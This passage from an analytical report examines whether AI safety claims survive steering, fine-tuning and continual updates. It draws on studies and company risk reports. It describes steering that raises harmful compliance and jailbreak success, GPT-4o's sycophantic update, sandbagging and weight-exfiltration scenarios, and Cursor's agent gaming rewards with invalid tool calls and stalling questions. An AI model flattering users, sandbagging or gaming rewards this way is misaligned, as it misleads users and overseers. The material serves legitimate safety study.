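Steering toward compliance and toward JSON output both had their intended effects. JSON steering, for example, raised Llama-2's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. But it also raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 0% to 11.5%. Compliance steering raised that share from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3, where the benefit was tiny because the model had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering.

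The JSON result is the more worrying of the two because developers have little reason to suspect a direction meant only to change the output format. They might expect a direction that suppresses refusals to suppress some warranted ones. Goodfire's removal of features associated with harm would not have caught the JSON direction.

Steering also made automated attacks more effective. One attack, which rewrites a harmful request until the model complies, succeeded on 77% of requests against the original Llama-2, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. The success rates of two other attacks rose by between 4 and 14 percentage points in a smaller test of 50 requests. All three models are old and small, and newer ones may be more resistant.

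Xiong and colleagues offer a simple picture of the cause. Suppose the model computes a score w·h for how harmful a request looks, and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Steering changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

If w·v is negative, steering makes every harmful request look less harmful to the model. The model accepts a request it would normally refuse once α exceeds (w·h − τ) / (−w·v), so the α required varies by request. Experiments support this account, with steering changing the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a model usually begins either to refuse or to help. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of steered harmful requests also fell on the harmless side of the boundary. Such maps distort distances, so that percentage is only a rough indication.

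### Side effects on other behaviors

Refusal is not the only behavior that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025, tested five steering methods on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, to invent fewer facts or to show less bias. They then measured what happened to everything else. If a model's score on dataset d goes from y_d to y′_d, the total side effect over n other datasets is

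√( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² ).

Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from canceling out, but it also means that an accidental improvement counts as a side effect.

Steering barely changed reasoning, with average side effects below 2%. It had the largest effects on moral and political judgments and on social behaviors, such as flattering the user or needlessly prolonging a conversation. Side effects in these areas averaged above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Some individual changes were much larger. Social behavior worsened by as much as 76%, and steering models away from inventing facts shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

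Two methods with the same goal can also have different side effects. In Llama, one method of discouraging unsupported claims also made the model contradict the text it was given less often, while another made it do so more often. A developer that replaces its "fewer invented facts" direction with a newer one therefore can't assume that the old test results still apply, even if the control looks the same to users.

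Siu and colleagues limited side effects with a filter that rejected any setting that changed the model's output on harmless prompts by more than a fixed amount. Without the filter, steering toward fewer refusals or fewer invented facts worked better, but side effects often more than doubled. A host could adopt a similar limit, but it should also measure the change on harmful prompts, because Xiong and colleagues saw the largest changes on those prompts.

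### Directions taken from a misaligned copy

As the previous section described, Nadaf turned a well-behaved model into a misaligned one by adding a few directions to its activations. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead obtained a direction by fine-tuning a copy of a model on insecure code, running the copy and the original on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaging the differences in activations. They then added the average difference to the original model's activations without changing its weights.

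The table gives the share of answers to a set of 313 harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

In all six models, steering with a direction extracted from fine-tuning did more damage than the fine-tuning itself. The extracted direction made Gemma and Llama worse on this test even though fine-tuning had not. A host that finds a fine-tuned copy harmless therefore cannot conclude that a steering direction taken from that copy is also harmless.

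The title somewhat overstates these results. Emergent misalignment usually means bad behavior in response to innocent questions, but both of the paper's benchmarks consist of harmful requests. The results show that training on an unrelated subject caused a broad loss of refusals. Nadaf's experiment used ordinary questions, so it is better evidence that steering can produce unprompted misbehavior.

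Directions taken from copies trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the danger depends on where a direction comes from. A user who picks from a vetted menu is unlikely to choose a harmful direction by accident. The risk is greater when a service lets users supply their own directions, or when someone shares ready-made directions for an open model.

### Steering as a repair

Steering can also improve a misaligned model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) extracted an honesty direction from the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 50 scenarios in which the model either admitted a mistake or covered it up. They then misaligned a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, and steered the copy with that direction.

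They used two methods that intervene only when needed. If v is scaled to length one, ρ = h·v measures how far the activations for a token lie in the honest direction. When ρ falls below a threshold, the first method replaces h with

h + (s − ρ)v,

which moves the activations to a target value s typical of honest answers. The second method moves them to the other side of the threshold, by an amount that grows with their distance from it. Neither method changes a token that is already above the threshold.

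| Measure | Original | Misaligned copy | Copy, first method | Copy, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on a standard test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

Both methods made the copy more honest than the original, but more than half of its misaligned answers remained. A developer that checked only honesty would have concluded that the model was repaired. The steering direction corrected the behavior it was derived from but only partly corrected the rest, so a developer whose safety claim relies on a steering repair should name the behaviors it retested.

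Both repair methods also lowered the ordinary Llama model's score on a general knowledge test. The first lowered it from 82.2% to 65.8%, because it altered many tokens in harmless text too, while the second lowered it only to 78.9%.

Honesty steering may be more useful as a test. In another experiment, an automated investigator tried to discover behaviors that other researchers had trained models to hide. It succeeded in about 83% to 91% of cases when it could steer the model toward honesty, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Testers can gather evidence this way even if customers can never steer the model.

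### What a host can control

Steering is easier for a host to supervise than fine-tuning in several ways. A fine-tuning customer can submit any dataset, and the host can't tell from the data alone how the fine-tuned model will behave. A steering customer supplies a few numbers, which the host can log with every request. If the host discovers that a setting causes harm, it can look up who used it and lower the limit for everyone within minutes.

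Steering adds no new information to a model, and Goodfire advised customers who needed new knowledge to fine-tune instead. An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is therefore more likely to hold under steering than under fine-tuning, although steering might still bring out knowledge that training had only suppressed.

Setting α to zero restores the original model immediately, but text the steered model has already written can still influence what it writes next. Cao and colleagues steered a model only while it processed the prompt and produced the first few tokens of its answer. Many of the answers were still harmful, because a model tends to continue the way it began. A host that turns steering off in the middle of a conversation should therefore also discard the steered text. Neither step undoes actions the model has already taken as an agent.

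Most of these advantages disappear if users can supply their own directions. A direction for a model of moderate size has thousands of coordinates, and even with a cap on how large α can be, a user can still push the model's activations in any direction.

### Testing a range of strengths

Suppose the developer in the earlier pharmacy example offers its warm-tone control at any strength from 0 to 2. It could test the model at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and report the worst result. A grid like this is a practical way to cover a continuous range, but few developers could do anything similar for all the datasets a customer might submit.

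But the worst setting may lie between two grid points. Cao and colleagues varied the strength of their direction in Qwen3.5-27B and measured the share of harmful answers:

| Strength α | Harmful, coherent answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2.5 | 37.38% |
| 3 | 12.78% |
| 5 | 0% |

A tester who tried only strengths 1, 3 and 5 would have reported a worst rate of 12.78%, about a third of the rate at 2.5. The paper's main comparison gives 23.32% for strength 3, so some other setting may have differed between the two experiments. The rate of zero at strength 5 is not evidence of safety, because the output was gibberish and only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Tests over a range of strengths should report coherence as well as harm.

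The faster behavior changes, the finer the grid of tested settings needs to be. If the harmful rate p never changes by more than L per unit of α, and the grid points are δ apart, then no untested setting can be worse than its nearest grid point by more than Lδ/2. Cao and colleagues' rate fell by about 25 percentage points between 2.5 and 3, so L was at least 49 points per unit. If L is 50, a developer that wants an error of at most one point needs a spacing of 0.04, or 51 settings between 0 and 2. The true L could be larger, and more testing can only raise the estimate.

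A developer can avoid this problem by making the control move in steps, so that users can select only from a finite set of settings it has tested. Herbster and colleagues give another reason for caution about untested settings. They found that when every token was steered by a fixed amount, small changes in layer or strength made the results sharply worse.

Combinations of controls are harder to test than single controls. Three controls with five positions each give 125 settings, but ten give nearly ten million. Testing each control separately is not enough, as the harm score from Xiong and colleagues' explanation illustrates. Suppose a request scores 5 and the model refuses anything above 3. At full strength, a warmth control lowers the score by 1.5 and a brevity control lowers it by 1.2. Either control alone leaves the score above 3, but together they lower it to 2.3 and the model complies.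 Real models are less regular, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller than the sum. If the developer lets users have at most two of the ten controls away from zero at a time, only 761 settings remain, which an automated test could cover.

A developer also learns little about long conversations from a grid of single questions. Herbster and colleagues had a steered model comfort a distressed user, played by another copy of the model, over ten turns. With fixed steering toward compassion, the share of repeated phrases within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and the replies became less coherent. They stayed compassionate, though, and replies steered with the selective methods stayed coherent. The experiment did not test whether harmful compliance also grows over a conversation. A developer could test this by running long conversations at the few grid settings that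 gave the worst results, including some conversations in which the user adjusts the steering control partway through.

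## What does a safety claim cover when the developer keeps changing the model?

Developers also update their own models after launch, make special versions for certain customers or staff, and in a few cases keep training a model on how people use it. Each change produces a variant, which the developer can test before anyone relies on it. But an update often replaces the old model for everyone at once and under the same name, so users may not notice the change.

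### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

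By its own count, OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024, roughly one every two or three months. Before the April update, it ran automated tests, safety tests and a small trial with users, and had experienced staff talk to the model. The automated results looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

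OpenAI later traced the change partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the effect of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A claim that "GPT-4o rarely flatters its users" could therefore have been true on April 23 and false on April 26. A propensity claim has to name a version of the model, and the developer has to repeat the relevant tests whenever the version changes. Repeating tests was not enough here because none of them measured flattery.

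### When a claim extends to the next model

Anthropic has tried to say in advance which later models a safety argument would cover. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might face in the future. The argument concerns sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

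Anthropic (2025) based the argument on Claude Opus 4, which it claimed was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic left out most of what it had learned from Opus 4's use after launch, so that the same kind of argument would work for a new model that nobody had used yet.

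The company also acknowledged that alignment "is very sensitive to the details of finetuning", so the conclusion would not automatically extend to similar models. It listed 13 assumptions, each with examples of events that would cast doubt on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains a revised list for Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares some of the entries.

| Assumption | What would cast doubt on it in 2025 | Change in February 2026 |
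|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every new model in wide use | Wide use of a newly fine-tuned model | None |
| Anthropic knows of no further misaligned goals that matter | An audit reports new concerning findings | The findings must be "major" |
| Its tests can detect skill at sabotage | A new method cuts Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test by more than half | Measured from Opus 4.6 |
| The model has not outgrown the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress | Measured from Opus 4.6 |
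| Backdoors, or hidden ways into software, are hard to insert | A similar model can insert an effective one | It must also persist undetected in production code, or Anthropic must find further security weaknesses |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic cannot or does not stop it | Assumption removed |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning, or an equivalent jump in pretraining | None |

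An event on the list means that Anthropic needs further evidence before applying the old conclusion, not that the model is unsafe. For a newly fine-tuned model, the company suggests repeating part of the audit and checking that the results are no more worrying than before.

Several of the February changes make the argument harder to invalidate. Audit findings now have to be more serious to invalidate it, and a backdoor has to survive in production code. Anthropic also removed a test for blackmail from its example of a short repeat audit. But it made the argument easier to invalidate by adding an assumption about outside safeguards. A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without another model noticing, would call that assumption into question. Removing the assumption about other developers is consistent with Anthropic's new expectation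 that some of them would use Opus 4.6.

### Small changes and moving baselines

Anthropic makes one exception to the rule that newly fine-tuned models need a fresh audit. It exempts a very small "patch" to a model it has already evaluated if the patch uses less than 5% of the computing power used to fine-tune that model and Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behavior.

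The limit on computing power offers little protection by itself. Training on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would almost certainly use far less than 5% of the fine-tuning budget of a leading model. The exception therefore depends almost entirely on Anthropic's reasons for expecting the behavior to stay the same. Anthropic would have better reason to expect this from a patch that corrects date formats than from one that teaches an agent to finish tasks without asking permission.

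Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 describes deliberate attempts by the company's researchers to train misaligned models. Small modifications to the normal training process did not readily produce a coherent or subtle misaligned goal. One model behaved unacceptably, but not consistently across settings. Models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when pressed. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's warning about fine-tuning, because a small change may make a model behave badly without giving it a hidden plan. They offer more reassurance about hidden plans than about bad behavior, and the evidence is weaker still because most of the models studied were less capable than Opus 4.6.

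Another difficulty is that the comparisons start from different models. Anthropic measures progress in reasoning from a fixed model, Opus 4 in the first list and Opus 4.6 in the second, but it measures growth in training from the most recent covered model in significant use. Suppose Anthropic replaces a covered model three times, and each replacement receives four times as much reinforcement learning as the last. No single step reaches the fivefold limit, but the third replacement has had 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much as the original model. The limit on training alone would not stop this chain, but the fixed comparisons would probably stop it before the third replacement, because so much extra training would normally improve reasoning.

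### The first models to test the conditions

Anthropic released three newer models before it finalized the pilot document on October 26, 2025. It decided that Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

For Opus 4.1, the company went through all 13 assumptions. Before release, it ran a short audit using an automated investigator, its published tests of misaligned behavior by agents, and SHADE-Arena, and found no major new cause for concern. It considered a short audit sufficient partly because it expected Opus 4.1 to behave much like Opus 4, given how it had built the model.

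Sonnet 4.5 had abilities that the argument did not address, and both it and Haiku 4.5 were more likely to recognize that they were being tested. Anthropic thought the argument would need at least minor revisions to cover them. The conditions had a practical effect, since the company used them to exclude two of its own products. Such an argument can also go out of date quickly: two of the three later models already fell outside this one by the day of publication.

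METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, reviewed the argument at Anthropic's request. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was within the stated scope and that the risk from any other model within that scope would also be low. It found no significant fault in Anthropic's reasoning on either point.

METR's agreement rests partly on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic removed from the public version its estimate of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought these redactions were justified and were the only ones that mattered to its assessment. But its reviewers could not directly verify the computing estimates either. Readers can check that Anthropic set a condition about gradual progress, but they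 have to trust Anthropic, and to a lesser degree METR, that Opus 4.1 met it.

METR also criticized the argument for Opus 4 in ways that affect any model covered later. It thought Anthropic had overstated how far its audit could rule out a model that recognizes tests and adjusts its behavior. Training might teach a model to do this without any visible reasoning. If the full audit of Opus 4 had this weakness, a shorter version for the next model would share it, and the two good results would not be independent. METR still considered such behavior unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and the experience with earlier models.

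A more minor criticism from METR was that Anthropic should have said more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. Without that information, it is hard to tell which changes to a model matter. If the case depends mostly on the model being unreliable at long tasks, a more capable update weakens it. If it depends mostly on the model not having bad goals, a new training reward might do more damage, even if capability stays the same.

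### Why good experience with one model is limited evidence about the next

Anthropic based its safety argument for Claude Opus 4.6 partly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5. People had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for high-stakes work, and nobody had reported signs that it was consistently pursuing dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and capabilities, so Anthropic considered a dramatic difference in alignment very unlikely.

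Anthropic says it cannot use this reasoning to declare all its future models safe. The reasoning requires an earlier model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and was watched closely enough for people to notice warning signs. Even then, someone could tamper with the next model's training data and change its behavior without changing its capabilities or the usual training practices.

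The GPT-4o update would have been a hard case for an argument from continuity. The earlier version had been in use for months and the new one was similar in most respects, but one added reward was enough to change how the model treated people. Such an argument is therefore more convincing when the developer can list what it changed and explain why each change should not affect the behavior in question.

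### Versions for staff and governments

In its February document, Anthropic assessed the risk from all its activities, including models it ran only internally. It focused on Opus 4.6 and argued that its other models posed similar or less risk. Most of them had done about as well in audits, were much less capable, or had fewer opportunities to cause harm. Anthropic separately assessed the two variants that fit this description least well.

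One model was a version of Opus that Anthropic had trained to refuse less often. The company uses such models to measure dangerous capabilities that refusals would hide, and to produce training data for its safety filters. Anthropic says this model was based on Opus 4.5 when it introduces the assessment, but on Opus 4.6 when it gives the results. The other was Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified government work.

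Anthropic tested both variants with an automated behavioral audit, in which one model puts another through simulated situations and a model scores the results. These were its main findings:

| Behavior | Opus with reduced refusals | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Almost never refused, even when instructed to | Helped significantly more often, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended |
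| Deception and sabotage | Modest increase, within the range of recent models | Little or no change |
| Character traits | Mild to moderate decline | Slight decline |
| Remarks about being tested | Fewer | Fewer |

The reduced-refusal model also cooperated significantly more with instructions describing it as having already copied its weights out of the company's control. It judged other models' help with harmful requests more leniently. Anthropic found no clear case of the model choosing to sabotage an evaluation.

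The rest of the assessment came from the parent models. Anthropic did not repeat its tests of capability, its study of behavior during training, or its work on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested without saying so. It expected the results to be very similar because both variants were lightly fine-tuned. It expected the same of the models' internal states, but with less confidence. It also thought there was a fairly low risk that fine-tuning had caused dramatic but subtle changes in any tendency to scheme.

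Earlier sections described evaluators who use a modified copy as evidence about the original. Anthropic instead used the original as evidence about the copy. This inference is again stronger for capabilities than for propensities, which the fine-tuning was meant to change. The fine-tuning also unintentionally made Claude Gov more compliant, so it changed the model's behavior at least slightly beyond what was intended.

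Whether this evidence is enough depends on what each variant does. Anthropic generally keeps the reduced-refusal model out of Claude Code, its coding agent, and out of ordinary advice work, so the model has fewer chances to commit sabotage. The main worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If the model hid a dangerous ability, Anthropic would underestimate what the ordinary version could do for a criminal who got around its safeguards. Anthropic considers sandbagging very unlikely but admits that it is hard to test for directly. It describes the parent model's good results as weak, indirect evidence against it.

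A reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.5 also serves as the investigator in these audits. A developer that uses a variant to test other models has a reason to examine it closely even if customers never use it, because a fault in the variant could affect the findings about every other model.

Anthropic has a limited view of how governments use its models, including Claude Gov, and says this makes realistic testing harder. It had to test Claude Gov with a simpler setup than it used for Opus 4.6, though it thought the difference unimportant for a model of this kind. It estimates that governments account for most of the sabotage risk that remains outside AI companies. It saw no reason for specific concern about sabotage by Claude Gov. That conclusion is reasonable on the evidence given, but there is less evidence than for the public model, and outside readers cannot see all of it because Anthropic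 redacted two notes to this part of the document.

For both variants, Anthropic was reassured by scores that stayed within the range of its other recent models. The baseline for this comparison also moves. If one release scores somewhat worse on deception and Anthropic accepts it, the range widens, and the next variant can score just as badly without standing out.

### Models that stay inside the company

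Anthropic published a separate assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, between its regular assessments. It judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models. It published the next full assessment in August.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, describes two models in it that outsiders cannot use. "Model 1" is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely even inside the company. "Model 2" is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic is keeping it for internal use. The conclusions about misalignment apply to both.

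A claim that covered only released products would have left out what may have been Anthropic's most capable model. Internal models also matter more for sabotage than you would expect from their number of users, because they can work on the company's own code, safety research and future models.

Model 2's similarity to the models Anthropic already knew well is harder to judge. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. If a rule extended old conclusions to any model less than three months ahead, whether it covered Model 2 would depend on the measure. The second test seems more relevant to sabotage of research.

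Anthropic also changed the unit of its claim. It now defines misalignment as a property of a computation that a model performs in a particular context, and defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from all such computations that nothing prevents. The total includes every computation by every variant, so in principle the claim leaves no gaps between models. But nobody can inspect all the computations, so the evidence still comes from tests of particular models, and Anthropic still has to argue that the results hold for other models.

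Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it explained that the higher estimate reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The models had not necessarily become worse. New evidence can weaken a claim about a model that has not changed, so a claim needs a date as well as a version. The August assessment covers events up to July 15, 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 later in July, before the assessment came out.

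### Training that continues on live use

Anthropic's method requires time to examine each important model, and some products change too quickly for that. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, described how it retrains the agent's model, Composer, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version, records how users respond to its work, turns those responses into rewards and trains the model on them. It then runs the new version through coding tests and releases it if it has not become significantly worse.

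At that pace, Cursor could release nearly 600 versions in four months, roughly the time between Anthropic's April and August assessments. Nobody could run a long alignment audit on each version. The checks Cursor described mainly protect code quality, which is what its customers notice first.

Cursor also reported two problems with the training. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so these failures carried no penalty, and Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, because the reward depended partly on the edits Composer made, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. The problems were mild compared with sabotage, but like GPT-4o's flattery, they arose because the model learned whatever earned the reward,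 which was not quite what the company wanted.

Frequent updates can also let a model's behavior worsen slowly without any single test detecting it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test tasks, and each update adds 0.1 percentage points. The developer runs 1,000 tasks on every version and compares the result with the previous version's. The difference between two such results typically varies by about 0.45 points through chance alone, so the test can't reliably detect an increase of 0.1. After 20 updates the rate has tripled to 3%, though every update passed. If the developer instead compares the twentieth update with the original, the test will probably detect the increase, because the difference is now two points and the chance variation is only about 0.6.

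A developer that retrains a model on live use should keep a fixed reference version and regularly test updated versions against it. It could also run a quick check on every update and a full audit at set intervals, as long as it limits how much the model may change between audits. Its safety claim would then cover versions within that limit, provided it has evidence that the quick check can detect when a version exceeds it.

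### Making continued training part of the argument

In the examples so far, further training could undermine the developer's earlier claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, introduced in the first section, instead relies on continued training to keep the claim true. It concerns a hypothetical, highly capable agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

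In debate training, two copies of a system argue about an answer and a judge rewards the more convincing one. The argument for safety has four steps:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest, because its opponent can point out a false statement and win.
3. The agent will not become much less honest in use, because the developer keeps training it through debate on the tasks it meets there.
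4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

After release, the agent will meet tasks unlike those it trained on, and its honesty might not extend to them. If the developer keeps training the agent through debates about the new tasks, dishonest answers lose and become less common. The safety claim therefore covers every version this process produces, as long as the process works, rather than one fixed set of weights.

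The tolerance for errors is just as important, because training can only correct a mistake after the agent has made it. Let eₜ be the probability that the agent's answer to task t is dishonest, and suppose training keeps the average over T tasks at or below ε:

(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T ≤ ε.

The expected number of dishonest answers is then at most εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 10,000 tasks, that is 10. Suppose sabotaging the research would take at least 200 false results. Markov's inequality, a general bound on how often a quantity can far exceed its average, puts the probability of reaching that number at no more than 10/200, or 5%. If one false result could cause a disaster, the bound gives no reassurance. The argument therefore suits research in which people repeat important experiments, but not an agent that can delete the only copy of something in a single action.

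Several other assumptions have to hold. The judge must reward honest arguments over persuasive ones, even when the debaters know far more than it does. A dishonest debater must not be able to build an argument so long and complex that its opponent cannot find the flaw. Training must also explore enough strategies, since an agent cannot be rewarded for a more honest way of answering that it never tries. A sufficiently capable agent might avoid such strategies on purpose. The sketch treats these as open research problems, so it describes what a developer would have to prove and does not claim that any present system qualifies.

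OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on feedback from use, as Cursor did with Composer, and in both cases some of the feedback rewarded the wrong behavior. More training of that kind would have made the problem worse, which is why the judge matters so much. Continued training supports a propensity claim only if the reward tracks the propensity closely enough, on new tasks as well as old ones.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

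Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, since software that reads scans may improve when retrained on new data. A significant change to an authorized device normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

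A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the software to also work with images from another brand of scanner. The second is a protocol for how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update to users. It also sets in advance the performance that a new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

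The FDA recommends limiting the number of changes so that the maker can test each one properly. The device must also keep its intended use, so software approved to find broken bones could not become a cancer detector under such a plan. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires another application.

Anthropic instead lists examples of events that would put a model outside the argument, and treats a new model as covered if none of them applies. It may therefore treat a model as covered despite an unforeseen kind of change. An FDA plan covers only the changes it describes, so unforeseen changes are excluded by default. The FDA also decides whether the plan is good enough before the maker uses it, whereas Anthropic writes its own conditions and decides when it has met them, with occasional outside review.

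The stricter approach would be hard to apply in full to a general-purpose model. The maker of a bone scanner, which has one job, can measure its errors against known diagnoses, but the developer of a chatbot with countless uses would need to name in advance every behavior that an update must not make worse. If OpenAI had followed such a plan in April 2025 and left sycophancy out of its required tests, the update could have passed them all. But the plan would also have had to describe the retraining method. Unless it already listed user ratings as a source of reward, adding them would have taken the update outside the plan, and OpenAI would have had to justify the new version before releasing it.

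## How can a claim about many possible models be stated and tested?

Under an FDA plan, a device maker names in advance the changes that an approval covers. A model developer can do something similar for changes that other people make by stating which models its safety claim covers and testing enough of them to support the claim.

### Five forms of claim

As before, m₀ is the unmodified model, R is the reachable set, p(m) is the rate at which model m behaves in the harmful way, and ε is the highest acceptable rate. R(b) is the set of variants that cost at most b to make. An action is anything a model does in use, such as answering a question or running a command.

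| What the claim covers | Logical form | Evidence it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original only | p(m₀) ≤ ε | Tests of m₀ under realistic conditions | It leaves out every variant |
| Every variant | p(m) ≤ ε for every m in R | A test of each variant, or a reason why none can misbehave | One bad copy makes it false |
| A share of use | Variants with p(m) ≤ ε carry out at least a share 1 − δ of all actions | Records of use, and tests of variants sampled by use | Few developers can see all the use, and the remaining share may do most of the harm |
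| A change envelope E | p(m) ≤ ε for every m in E | Tests throughout E, and triggers for a new test | People can modify the model in ways outside E, and an untested variant inside E may misbehave |
| Variants below a cost b | p(m) ≤ ε for every m in R(b) | Serious attempts to make a bad variant for b or less | Costs fall, and an expensive variant becomes free once someone shares it |

If customers cannot change the model, R contains only m₀, so all five claims are equivalent. If they can, the claim about every variant implies the other four, but none of those four implies it.

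### Why the claim about every variant is false for open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can write a few hundred examples of harmful medical advice and train a copy of the model to give such advice. R includes every variant that someone could produce, so the claim that p(m) ≤ ε for every m in R is false even if nobody has made such a copy.

Malicious fine-tuning works on practically every capable model, including the best-behaved open ones, so its success is weak evidence about the original model's propensities. Kaur (2026) explains why in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against a safe one. If the two probabilities are equal, the outcome doesn't help an evaluator tell which kind of model she has. She learns more from how much the attack cost and how capable the resulting copy is.

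The safety case must therefore cover deliberately harmful copies without relying on their dispositions. It can rely on limited capability (the inability argument described earlier), small added risk, cost, or defenses outside the model.

The capability argument needs evidence from many kinds of tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites several earlier works for the view that a model's robustness to diverse attacks would be convincing evidence that it lacks the internal machinery for the harmful behavior. In its own experiments, two safeguards for open models were useful "but not unbreakable". Tse and colleagues list eight kinds of modification that a worst-case test should cover: fine-tuning, steering, direct editing of the weights, pruning, storage at lower precision, merging, inserting backdoors, and distillation, which means training another model on the original model's outputs.

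The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with alternatives such as closed models and other technologies. This standard works better for deliberate harm than for accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model with good intentions is worse off if the result goes wrong more readily than the model it would otherwise have used, and models trained on the same data differed greatly on the EMERGE benchmark. To check for such differences, a developer can fine-tune its own model and its competitors' models on the same ordinary datasets and compare the resulting copies.

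Defenses outside the model have to belong to someone other than the person running the copy. As *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*  (2026) points out, users of an open model can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. They cannot disable a bank's fraud checks or a software project's rule that a person must review every contribution. If one check misses 10% of attacks and another misses 5%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 0.5% get past both. But the checks may share a weakness. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore uses bounds that hold whatever the relationship between the checks:

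max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Here the upper bound is 5%, ten times the figure that assumes independence.

The developer still needs a propensity claim, because many people will run the weights as published or modify them for innocent reasons. These users want the model to behave well, and whether it does depends on its tendencies. The developer can claim that p(m) ≤ ε for the original model and for every variant in R_B, the set of variants that people with no harmful aim might plausibly make.

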